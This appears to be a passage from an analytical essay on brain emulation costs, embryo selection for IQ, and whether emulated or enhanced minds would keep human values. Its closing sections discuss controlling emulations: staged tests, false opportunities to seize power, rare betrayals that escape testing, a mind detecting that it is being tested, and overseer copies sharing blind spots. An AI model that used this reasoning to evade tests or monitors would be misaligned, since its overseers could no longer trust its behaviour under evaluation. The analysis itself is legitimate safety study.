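Whether the brain model counts as an "emulation", the weaker term, depends on the definition. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), requires nearly all of the brain's neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types and activity on the timescale of spikes. Shiu's model has about 91 per cent of the neurons, which meets the report's 90 per cent threshold but not the website's 95 per cent. It also has a limited variety of cell types, since its neurons differ mainly in whether they excite or inhibit others. A model could meet all of these minimum requirements and still behave quite unlike the original brain.

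### Why frozen connections matter

The connections in Shiu's model and in BAAIWorm never change. In a living brain, some synapses strengthen or weaken within a fraction of a second. Other changes take minutes or hours, and synapses appear and disappear over days and weeks. Neuroscientists think these slower changes store memories. A model of a human brain without them might briefly hold a conversation, but it could not form a lasting memory of it.

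Such a model would be of little use for an intelligence explosion. An emulated engineer could not learn from a failed design, get used to a new tool or follow an argument that took a week to develop. Hanson's proposal that lenders pay to train one copy in a new trade and then duplicate it would not work either. A frozen copy might still be valuable for short, routine jobs, since its owner could restart it from the same saved state each time. It could leave itself notes, but it would have to reread them after every restart and could draw only on those it had time to read.

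Finding the rules of learning may be harder than mapping the wiring. A scan destroys the tissue, so it shows each synapse at a single moment and can't show how it changes later. Experiments have produced approximate rules. In one of the best known, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. Simple versions of this rule fail when neurons fire in rapid bursts. Nobody knows whether better versions would work for a whole brain over months or years, and small errors might change a person's character, as some drugs do.

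Researchers might have to solve this problem only once. Much of what makes one person's knowledge different from another's is presumably stored in the brain's wiring, while the rules for changing that wiring are similar in everyone. If so, the first emulation that could learn would be extremely difficult to produce, but later ones would mainly require another scan.

### The price and speed of one emulation

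Even if researchers solve all these problems, growth would still depend heavily on the cost of the hardware for each copy, according to the economic models. On their website, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes) of memory.

An informal calculation from 2026 converts such requirements into a number of chips and a price. Its author worked out parts of it with an AI model, and all the figures are rough. It assumes 170 trillion synapses and a program that updates the whole brain 10,000 times a second. If each update of a synapse takes eight operations, the synapses need

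170 × 10¹² × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The neurons themselves add only about 2 per cent. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can do about 67 trillion of these irregular operations a second, so one emulation would need about 200,000 H100s.

Most of this work is unnecessary, though. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second or less, and between spikes the state of a synapse fades along a predictable curve. A program can wait until the next spike arrives, then calculate the synapse's new state in about 100 operations. At one spike a second, each synapse needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The neurons then account for most of the arithmetic, and about 5,000 chips could handle it.

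Memory then becomes the main limit, because the computer must store the state of every synapse, even when the synapse is inactive. At 16 bytes per synapse, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. The variables needed for learning would roughly double this, but storing some numbers less precisely would reduce the total to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so that would take about 40,000 chips. If engineers could delete the weakest synapses without harming the mind, 10,000 or 20,000 chips might be enough, but nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model.

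At $2 per chip-hour, renting 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. Across the range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, the cost is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

The same calculation gives a maximum speed of about five times that of a human. The computer must finish each update within 100 microseconds to run in real time, and within 20 to run at five times human speed. With 20,000 chips, each one simulates about 4.3 million neurons, which takes about 11 microseconds per update and leaves 9 for exchanging signals with other chips. At ten times human speed, each update would have to finish in 10 microseconds, less than the arithmetic alone takes. Adding chips would reduce the work per chip, but at a hundred times human speed each update would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a signal takes to travel between chips and back.

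The cost of an emulation limited by memory would not rise in proportion to its speed, contrary to Hanson's assumption, because its owner would have to rent all 20,000 chips even to run it slowly. Running it five times faster on the same chips would cut the price of an hour of thought from $40,000 to $8,000, so owners would have a strong reason to run each copy as fast as the hardware allowed before paying for another.

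The inputs agree fairly well with the 2025 report, but this is not an independent check, because the calculation takes its figures per neuron and per synapse from that report. The number of synapses is less certain. Published estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The best estimate for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is 164 trillion, and one simulation of the human cerebellum used 5.4 trillion, so 170 trillion is a reasonable total. If the true number were 1,000 trillion, the memory needed and the price would be almost six times higher.

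The team's report puts the computation needed for emulating a mouse brain at about 10¹⁴ operations a second, but its website gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵. The lower figure seems to cover only the neurons. The higher one fits the human estimate much better for a program that updates every synapse at every step.

Existing simulations give reason for caution about how fast an emulation could run. One Chinese project simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips, but it included only 47.8 trillion synapses and inferred the connections from coarse brain data. The simulation ran about 120 times slower than a real brain, and a Japanese simulation of the cerebellum ran 578 times slower. To reach five times human speed, an emulation would have to run about 600 times faster than the Chinese simulation, with more than three times as many synapses.

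Newer chips should help with memory. Zanichelli and colleagues mention one with 288 gigabytes, and about 7,000 of those could hold 2 petabytes. But each would have to simulate nearly three times as many neurons, so the emulation would run more slowly unless the chips were also much faster.

### How many copies the world could run

All these figures assume that an emulation must reproduce the brain's biology. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead estimated how much computing power would be enough to match what the brain can do. His central estimate was about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which fifteen H100s could supply. That is roughly 10,000 times less than the requirement on the report's website.

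How many copies could exist depends largely on which of these estimates is right. *AI 2027* forecast that the world would have computing power equal to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If all of it ran emulations, each estimate would give the following number of copies.

| Assumption | H100s per copy | Rent per hour | Copies worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating every synapse at every step | 210,000 | $420,000 | 190 |
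| Updating only after spikes, all synapses kept | 40,000 | $80,000 | 1,000 |
| The same, with some weak synapses deleted | 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,000 |
| The same, with most synapses deleted | 10,000 | $20,000 | 4,000 |
| Carlsmith's estimate | 15 | $30 | 2.7 million |

Running 2,000 copies at five times human speed would require every AI chip in the world. Together they could think for as many hours as 10,000 people who never slept. With 1 per cent of the chips, there would be 20 copies. Even 2,000 would be too few to replace human workers or greatly increase the number of researchers, though they might still matter if every copy were of an exceptional scientist.

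The copies would also cost more than human workers at first. Compared with a highly paid professional who costs $200 an hour, an hour of emulated thought would cost 40 times as much if the emulation ran at five times human speed, and 200 times as much at normal speed. If the price of computing halved every two years, as Hanson assumed in his 2001 model, emulations would become competitive in about 11 to 15 years. The high cost would delay the wage collapse he forecast by that long, but it would not refute the forecast.

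On Carlsmith's estimate, emulations would be cheaper than professionals from the start, and there could be millions of them. But his figure is for ability in general, not for copying a particular person. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory in total, which is about one bit for every 18 synapses in a brain with 170 trillion. A copy could fit only if nearly all the detail in a person's wiring turned out to be unnecessary or easy to compress.

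Engineers might try to achieve this by training a smaller neural network to imitate the full emulation. The smaller network could probably reproduce a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but it would be much harder to check that it would learn the same lessons from a year of work. Producing the training data might also require running the expensive full emulation for a long time. The case for cheap copies therefore depends on a degree of compression that nobody has demonstrated, even for a fly.

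### When it might arrive

The cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 in 1986 to about $100 in 2025, halving roughly every five years. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of just over one cent per neuron, which is another 13 halvings. If the cost keeps falling at the same rate, a rough estimate for reaching that point is the 2090s, close to Chalmers's guess of 2100 for simulating the cells and their connections.

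The extrapolation could easily be wrong by decades, because it compares different animals and progress has recently been much faster than the average. The human work needed for each fly neuron fell about 35-fold within a few years, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest software reduces some important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more. If such gains continued, the wiring map could come much sooner. However, the trend is no guide to how soon researchers will understand learning or be able to infer a cell's behaviour from its structure.

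Progress on smaller animals will give earlier warning. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the first complete map of a larval zebrafish brain within one or two years. The map would be especially useful if it came from the fish whose activity other researchers had already recorded for ZAPBench. Zanichelli and colleagues think a mouse programme would cost between $100 million and about $1 billion, and that a successful mouse emulation would probably attract massive investment in a human one.

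Advanced AI could shorten the schedule by taking over the tracing, experiment design and programming. Technicians or robots would still have to prepare the tissue, which takes weeks, and neurons grown for experiments on learning would still need one to three months to mature. The project would presumably also scan at least one mouse first, because a mistake in scanning a human brain would destroy it without producing a usable scan. The informal calculation from 2026 gives a minimum of about six months, even if everything works the first time and money is plentiful, with more than a year being more likely.

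## How much human intelligence could be raised, and how fast

Nobody has emulated a human brain, but several companies already sell a modest form of cognitive enhancement called embryo selection. Couples using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produce more embryos than they need. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA from a few cells and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score. Because this method selects among the couple's embryos without altering their genes, the gain depends on how much the embryos differ and how well the score predicts those differences.

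### The arithmetic of embryo selection

Compared with choosing an embryo at random, the expected gain in IQ is

gain = *i*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, which means about two thirds of people score within 15 points of the average of 100. *R*² is the share of the variance in IQ that the polygenic score predicts among unrelated people. The formula divides *R*² by 2 because polygenic scores have only half as much variance among siblings, who inherit all their variants from the same two parents. The factor *i*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve is expected to be.

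Suppose the score predicts 5 per cent of the variance in IQ. The predicted IQs of one couple's embryos then have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.025, or about 2.4 points. The best of ten embryos is expected to score 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the gain is about 3.7 points. If the score predicts 20 per cent, the gain is 7.3 points.

| Embryos | *i*(*n*) | Gain at *R*² = 0.05 | Gain at *R*² = 0.20 | Gain at *R*² = 0.50 |
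|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Predicting intelligence better from genes improves embryo selection more than adding embryos does. Predicting four times as much of the variance doubles the gain, while going from ten embryos to a thousand only slightly more than doubles it.

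The last column corresponds to the assumptions in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which brought the idea to wider attention. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), which quotes the paper, reports that the pair simulated 10 million couples whose embryos differed in IQ with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos was 11.5 points above the average. This gain would require a score that predicts half of all variance in IQ. Shulman and Bostrom thought embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

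### Tests on real genomes

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested the method with the polygenic scores then available. They took the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests, paired the genomes at random and simulated ten embryos for each pair. Their score predicted 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. The best embryo was about 3 IQ points above the average of all ten. With five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, the gain was about 2.5 points.

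Karavani and colleagues used height to test how predictions work out in adults, because their score predicted height much better than it predicted IQ. They treated the grown-up children in 28 families, almost ten per family, as if they had been embryos in a single IVF cycle. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the siblings' average in five others.

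Predictions for IQ are even less certain. In one example, a polygenic score explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ, and average parents choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is 106, but it could easily be anywhere from 88 to 125, and has about a one-in-four chance of being below 100. Even that range is optimistically narrow, because it assumes that the polygenic score and the parents' IQs together capture everything heritable.

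The number of usable embryos also limits the gain from selection. About 35 per cent of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60 per cent when she is 40. A 40-year-old woman with ten embryos would therefore have about four to choose from, and a gain of 7.3 points would fall to 4.9.

### Why prediction is weaker within families

The formula also overestimates the gain if *R*² comes from comparing unrelated people. Parents who carry variants associated with education tend to pass on those variants and also provide a home that favours schoolwork. A polygenic score picks up both effects. But all of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, so only the direct effect of the genes can help the parents choose among them. Scores can also reflect differences between regions or social groups, which don't help predict how siblings will differ.

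Researchers disagree about the size of this problem. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, by Lin, Procopio and colleagues, attributed about half of polygenic scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational traits to differences between families. That share was smaller for height and body mass index. This limitation is acceptable for most uses of the scores, but King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* identifies embryo selection as the case where prediction within families matters.

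A newer score seems to lose much less. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Among people in general, a score one standard deviation higher went with cognitive ability 0.52 standard deviations higher, after a correction for the unreliability of the test. Among siblings, the figure was 0.46. Squaring 0.46 gives an *R*² of about 0.21, which implies a gain of 7.4 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The two studies used different scores, and a score that relies more on education data probably reflects family circumstances more.

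### What companies sell

In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a score that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), this is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Parents without a score would choose at random, so the gain should be measured against the average embryo. The company's white paper puts that gain at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 points with five. Nucleus states that its score predicts 19 per cent of the variance between siblings, after adjusting for the reliability of the test, which also implies a gain of about 7 points with ten embryos.

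A week before the launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's objection and the 7-point estimate can both be right, because a score can raise the average result even if it usually fails to pick the best embryo, as the height data from the 28 families illustrate.

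Such scores may have little room left to improve, because most use only common variants. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis, estimated that common variants explain at least 33 per cent of the variance in intelligence scores, which would limit the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* put the limit at about 6. If the lower estimate is right, a gain of 7 points is impossible with common variants alone. Rare variants may account for more than half of the genetic variation in cognitive ability, but finding their effects would require sequencing the genomes of many millions of people.

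The children born after this kind of screening are still too young to settle the question. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that the oldest are a little over five, and that there were an estimated few hundred in 2025. Full sequencing, scoring and selection typically cost $50,000 to $200,000 a cycle. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, reports that another company, Herasight, also screens embryos for IQ.

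Laws on embryo selection differ greatly between countries. Karavani and colleagues reported that, as of 2019, clinics in the United States could offer selection for any trait, while Israel and China prohibited selection for traits. Much of Europe allowed genetic testing of embryos only when there was a high risk of a serious medical condition. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening in the clinic, but this is professional guidance, and companies still sell the screening.

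Parents also care about other traits. Jonathan Anomaly, interviewed in the RiotIQ podcast episode *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, said most do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. If parents give equal weight to *T* unrelated traits, the gain in each is divided by √*T*. A couple who weighed IQ equally with three other traits would gain about 3.7 IQ points instead of 7.3.

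### Several generations in the laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger changes from iterated embryo selection, which Shulman had first described in 2009. A laboratory would choose the best embryos from several couples, take stem cells from those embryos, turn the cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. It would then repeat the process with the best of the new embryos. They thought each round might take six months or less, so several generations of selection could happen before any child was born.

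If each round added 11.5 points, five rounds would add about 58 points in two and a half years. With a score that predicts 20 per cent of the variance, five rounds would add about 36. Both totals are too high, because selection gradually uses up the variation it depends on. The score would also become less reliable, because many of the variants it uses have no effect themselves but lie close to variants that do, and each round of reshuffling separates some of them.

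*Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopaedia entry on the method, describes making human eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown this way. The American company Conception is trying to make human eggs from blood cells, but in 2019 Karavani and colleagues thought such methods were not close to being used in human reproduction.

To avoid inbreeding during iterated selection, the laboratory would need many donors or would have to devote some of its selection to removing harmful recessive variants. The resulting children would be less closely related to the people who raised them, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might make the method less appealing.

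Another problem is the lack of feedback. A cattle breeder can see how one generation turns out before planning the next. A laboratory that bred ten generations of embryos would not know for twenty years whether the children were more intelligent or had some serious defect that the score could not detect.

### How much room there is above the present range

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, the physicist Hsu (2014) argued that human intelligence is nowhere near a genetic limit. If it were close to one, iterated selection would be of little use. Hsu co-founded Genomic Prediction, which sells embryo screening, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

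Hsu estimated that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a small amount. If their effects simply add up, one standard deviation of intelligence corresponds to roughly 100 favourable variants, the square root of 10,000. He guessed that the mathematician John von Neumann was six standard deviations above average, and so had about 600 more favourable variants than most people. Someone with all 10,000 would be about 100 standard deviations above average.

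That figure doesn't account for how common each variant is, as Hsu acknowledged. His worked example gives a lower figure. It assumes that the average person has 1,000 unfavourable variants and that someone three standard deviations above average has 900. Each standard deviation therefore corresponds to about 33 fewer variants, and removing all 1,000 would add 30 standard deviations, which is still far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

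Two kinds of evidence support the assumption that the effects add up. One is that the similarity between relatives' IQs rises in proportion to the genes they share. Hsu cites a correlation of 0.77 for identical twins raised apart and 0.38 for ordinary siblings raised apart, who share half as many. The other is the success of plant and animal breeding. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content in maize, the difference between the high-oil and low-oil strains was about 32 times the original standard deviation. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens.

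The maize figure is the distance between two strains bred in opposite directions, so neither moved that far from the starting point. The chickens also show that a limit can come from outside the genetic model. A hen needs about a day to form an egg, which limits how often she can lay and could not have been predicted by counting favourable variants.

Extrapolation is the most serious weakness in Hsu's argument. Hsu explains that interactions between genes may be common but hard to notice, because two rare variants seldom occur in the same person. Adding up the effects of individual variants would then describe existing people well, but that would not be evidence that it works for a genome that differs from theirs at a thousand places. Removing rare unfavourable variants is probably safer than adding new ones, because each would be replaced with the version that most people already have, but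 nobody has ever had all the common versions at once.

The IQ scale also stops being meaningful at the extremes. IQ scores are based on a person's rank in the population, and only about one person in a billion would be six standard deviations above average. At 30 standard deviations there is nobody to compare with, so we can't infer from the score what such a mind could do.

Trade-offs between traits might become important much earlier. Variants that raise IQ tend to reduce the risk of most psychiatric disorders, but Karavani and colleagues note that they tend to increase the risk of autism and anorexia. Raising IQ by a few points should have little effect on these risks, but strong selection could have a large effect. For example, breeding for higher production has caused serious health problems in dairy cattle and broiler chickens. The laboratory could select against known side effects,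 but the gain in intelligence would then be smaller.

### Editing genes

Gene editing could in principle change the variants directly instead of relying on chance to combine them. Hsu's data suggested that about 40 variants separate people who differ by one standard deviation (15 IQ points), so each correct edit might add about 0.4 points, and a 15-point gain would require roughly 40 successful edits in one embryo.

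Embryo editing is far from that. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable a single gene, in an attempt to protect them from HIV. Some of the girls' cells appeared to carry different edits from others. A court later sent him to prison. Editing for intelligence would also require knowing which genetic variants cause differences in intelligence. Embryo selection can use a marker that merely lies near the causal variant, but editing that marker would do nothing.

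Adults would gain much sooner if doctors could edit DNA in the cells of a living brain. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a life-threatening metabolic disease by correcting one letter of DNA in his liver cells. Such treatments pass from the blood into the liver more easily than into the brain, and raising intelligence would require many edits in a large share of the brain's neurons. Even perfect editing might achieve little in an adult, since many of the genetic variants that affect intelligence probably act while the brain is growing.

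### Drugs, brain stimulation and implants

Stimulant drugs have the best trial evidence of any method for adults, but their effects are small. In a 2020 meta-analysis of trials in healthy people, Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate, a treatment for attention deficit disorder, improved test performance by about 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil, which keeps people awake, by 0.12. On an IQ scale, these gains would be about 3 and 2 points while the drug lasted. Dextroamphetamine had no clear effect.

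Research is more like a problem with too many possible solutions to check than like a short memory test. In 2023, Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people this kind of problem, asking them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a virtual knapsack. All three drugs made participants work longer and try more combinations, but their final selections were worth slightly less than on a placebo. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs, which is a bad sign for using the drugs to enhance scientists.

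Brain stimulation has even weaker support. A common method passes a small electric current through the scalp. In 2015, Horvath and colleagues reviewed studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on any cognitive measure. Other researchers criticised how the review combined the studies, and repeated sessions might work better, but nobody has demonstrated a large, lasting gain in general ability.

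Brain–computer interfaces have made impressive progress in restoring lost abilities. In 2023 Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly could produce 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy person would communicate more slowly with this device than by talking. Faster implants may change that, but they would improve a scientist's work only if the speed of typing and reading limited it.

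### Whether more intelligence brings more discovery

A higher IQ matters for an intelligence explosion only if it leads to more discovery. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked for such a link among 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The contest has six problems, worth 42 points in total. Each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications later in life and 4.3 per cent more citations. Someone who scored one standard deviation (11 points) higher would therefore have about a third more publications and 60 per cent more citations.

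The gap was much wider for exceptional work. Gold medallists who earned a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, as people with a doctorate from a top-ten department.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed gifted children from the age of 13 into middle age. According to Hsu, all the participants scored in about the top 1 per cent, but those at the one-in-10,000 level were considerably more likely than the lowest quarter to earn a doctorate, publish research or obtain a patent. Differences in ability therefore seem to predict achievement even among very able people.

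Neither study changed anyone's ability. Agarwal and Gaule do not try to separate inborn talent from practice, and a love of mathematics may lead a teenager both to train harder for the Olympiad and to write more papers later. Embryo selection that raises performance on a reasoning test might not increase that enthusiasm.

Circumstances also strongly affect research output. Contestants from low-income countries published 34 per cent less than those from rich countries with the same Olympiad score, and received 56 per cent fewer citations. This difference equals the effect of about 13 Olympiad points. Giving talented people in low-income countries the same opportunities might help research as much as a considerable enhancement of intelligence, and it could start with people who are already adults.

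A small rise in the average could still greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. If everyone gained 7 points and the spread stayed the same, about four times as many people would have an IQ above 145. If only one birth in a hundred involved selection, the number above 145 would rise by about 3 per cent.

### A cycle of twenty-five years

With embryo selection, each cycle of an intelligence explosion would take about 25 years, because a child chosen today must grow up and train before working on better methods. Even if every couple in the world started using it now, it would take about 65 years to replace everyone in a research profession whose members work from age 25 to 65.

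The Olympiad results allow a very rough estimate of the gain from each cycle. Suppose one standard deviation of IQ raises research output by a third, as one standard deviation of Olympiad score does. A gain of 7.3 points would then raise output by about 15 per cent, and the 36 points from five rounds of iterated selection would roughly double it. The table shows the resulting growth if each cycle repeats the gain and every researcher benefits. It ignores the delay in replacing older colleagues.

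| Gain in output per cycle | Growth with 25-year cycles | Doubling time | Growth with 5-year cycles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.6% a year | 124 years | 2.8% a year | 25 years |
| 50% | 1.6% a year | 43 years | 8.4% a year | 9 years |
| 100% | 2.8% a year | 25 years | 15% a year | 5 years |

If research productivity in the US economy kept falling at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, research effort would have to increase about 3.6-fold in each 25-year cycle to keep growth steady. Even doubling every researcher's output would not be enough by itself, and one round of embryo selection would contribute only a small part of the required increase. Repeating the selection for a century would raise average IQ by at most 29 points, about as much as raw test scores rose during the last century through the Flynn effect. That rise did not start an intelligence explosion, although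 Flynn doubted that it reflected a general increase in intelligence.

The first enhanced geneticists would also find it hard to improve embryo selection. A score that predicted 50 per cent of the variance instead of 20 would raise the gain from ten embryos only from 7.3 to 11.5 points. They would have to develop a more powerful method, such as iterated selection or reliable editing of many genes. Both would increase the gain in each cycle, but neither would shorten childhood, and researchers have to grow up before they can start work. Dairy breeders, by contrast, achieved much of their recent progress by shortening each generation, using DNA to judge bulls at birth instead of waiting to see how they turned out.

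This slow pace would make a transition through embryo selection unusually easy to control. Governments would have decades to observe the first enhanced children and only a small number of clinics to regulate. A national ban might have limited effect because wealthy couples could travel abroad, but it would still slow a process that depends on millions of births.

A method that worked on adults would remove the wait, because researchers could test it in months, use it on people who were already trained, and treat the same people again when a better version appeared. Bostrom pointed out that a safe drug that improved the thinking of the world's 10 million scientists by 1 per cent would be worth about as much as 100,000 more scientists. With a 15 per cent gain from each new version, research output would double every 25 years if versions came five years apart, and every five years if they came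 annually. Each treatment would have to add to the effect of the earlier ones, though, and the drugs tested so far have not been shown to improve research.

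## Whether an emulated or enhanced person would keep human values

The danger a faster or more intelligent mind would pose to other people depends largely on what it wants. An AI designed from scratch might want almost anything, whereas an emulation or an enhanced person would start with the motives of a particular human being. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon therefore described emulations as "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI.

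A project could also choose to scan a volunteer with a long record of honesty and restraint, and compare the emulation's answers with those she gave in interviews before her death. It could save the emulation, test it in difficult situations and restart it from the saved state. Salamon thought that such repeated testing, combined with narrow roles, could make an emulation's behaviour more predictable than has ever been possible with humans.

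Nobody can restart an enhanced person, but she has a body, so police can arrest her. She also has a family and the same legal duties as everyone else. If she was enhanced through embryo selection, she spends two decades growing up among ordinary people before she has any power.

Human values don't guarantee good behaviour. Salamon said that emulations would share our values, but added that this has downsides and showed a picture of marching soldiers. Many people behave well partly because others can stop them if they don't.

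### Errors that take years to show

Researchers don't yet know the rules by which the brain learns, and an emulation with slightly wrong rules might gradually become a different person. The brain uses dopamine partly to signal that something turned out better than expected, which strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, and their side effects show how an emulation's values could change. These drugs can change what patients want while leaving their memories and intelligence intact. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported that 17 per cent of patients taking them had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7 per cent of patients not taking them.

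An emulation whose reward signals were slightly too strong would be like a patient who took such a drug every day and could not stop. Suppose the error makes one habit grow 0.1 per cent stronger each day than it should. After a month the habit is 3 per cent too strong, which would be hard to tell from an ordinary change of mood. After a year it is 44 per cent too strong, and after ten years it is 38 times as strong as it should be. Real brains have mechanisms that keep connections from growing too strong, so the error might never get that far. But these mechanisms are slow and only partly understood, and an emulation could also reproduce them incorrectly.

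Engineers might make the problem worse by using machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge. For example, they could train a substitute for an unknown learning rule until the emulation did its job well. Good performance is easier to measure than human character, so the substitute might work well and still not learn as a human does. The emulation might then closely resemble the original over half a minute but drift further from it each month.

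Restarting the emulation from its first saved state would undo the drift, but it would also erase everything it had learned since then. That would be a serious loss for an emulated researcher, whose value depends on what she has learned from earlier experiments.

### Minds that edit themselves

Deliberate edits could change an emulation's values faster than errors would. Salamon warned that emulated brains "can become inhuman fast" once someone starts editing them. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes a prediction, apparently from a paper by Shulman, that most such experiments would leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, while a few might make them more productive. An owner would presumably keep the productive versions, which would not necessarily be kind.

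There is a good argument that a mind would protect its own values. A mother who loves her children has a strong reason to refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to them, because she judges the pill by the values she has now. An emulation should refuse a similar edit to its values for the same reason.

The argument works best for a single change with known effects. Few edits to a brain would be like that, and people also have conflicting desires that they might want to remove. An emulated engineer might reduce her boredom to finish a project, then feel guilty about neglecting her friends and reduce the guilt too. With less guilt and less boredom, she might no longer see much point in having friends. She would have approved each edit, but before the first one she would have refused the final result. Afterwards, she might not want to go back, like the emulation in Sotala's example that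 cures its grief with a delusion.

A rule against self-editing would prevent an emulation's values from drifting over successive edits, but it would also block the main route from emulation to quality superintelligence. A looser rule might allow an edit only if the original saved version approved it after seeing how an edited copy behaved for a year. This would compare each edited version with the original instead of with the version before it. However, the original might not understand the later edits, and a persuasive successor who knew exactly how she thought might talk her into approving them.

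### Speed, isolation and power

Even a perfect copy that never edited itself would live in circumstances no human has experienced. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would wait almost 17 hours for a reply that took a biological friend one minute. A Gizmodo article on Sandberg's work raises the question of "time-rate rights", meaning whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can take part in ordinary society. Other emulations running at the same speed could keep it company, but they would form their own society, which could develop a century's worth of customs in five weeks without any biological human taking part.

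Sudden power is harder to prepare for. A volunteer earned her good record while colleagues, a boss and neighbours could object to what she did, so it is weak evidence of how she would behave if she could outthink all of them. Some people with great power have behaved well, but a project would rely on one person whose past could not include anything comparable.

The obvious reply is to test the emulation in stages. The project could start with short runs and no outside connections, then give the emulation more time, speed and responsibility as it passed each test. It could also offer the emulation false opportunities to seize power and see whether it took them. Starting each run from the same saved state would prevent the emulation from remembering earlier tests.

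Such tests would catch frequent misbehaviour but could miss rare betrayals. If an emulation behaves well in 300 independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of betrayal is below about 1 per cent per trial. With a 1 per cent chance each time, at least one betrayal would still be more likely than not over 100 real opportunities. The trials might not be independent, since they all start from the same mind, and an intelligent emulation might guess that it was being tested.

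Tests for slow drift would also take a long time. At five times human speed, following an emulation for 20 subjective years would take four calendar years, and testing several copies at once would not shorten that. At the earlier estimate of $8,000 for an hour of thought, following one emulation for that long would cost about $1.4 billion.

Other copies could also act as overseers. They would think at the same speed as the emulation they supervised, so they could follow its work in a way that biological humans could not. But copies of one person share that person's blind spots. If three independent reviewers each miss a problem 20 per cent of the time, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If the three are identical copies looking at the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it may stay close to 20 per cent. Emulations of several different people would make better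 overseers, but each would have to be scanned and tested.

### When a safety measure is a wrong

All these forms of control assume that the project may treat the emulation as a program, which can be paused without harming anyone. If the emulation is a person, pausing it is like putting someone to sleep without asking, and never restarting it is more like killing them. Resetting an emulation destroys everything it has learned and felt since the saved state. Losing an hour might resemble the memory loss that some sedatives cause, but losing ten years would be much closer to killing the person the emulation had become.

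Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, discussed the problem first for animals, whose emulations have an uncertain moral status. He proposed a principle of analogy, quoted by the bioethics news site BioEdge, which is to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. A researcher would then owe a virtual mouse the same care as a laboratory mouse. This is a modest demand for mice, since laboratories are already allowed to experiment on them under rules, but for humans it would rule out most of the safety measures above, at least without consent.

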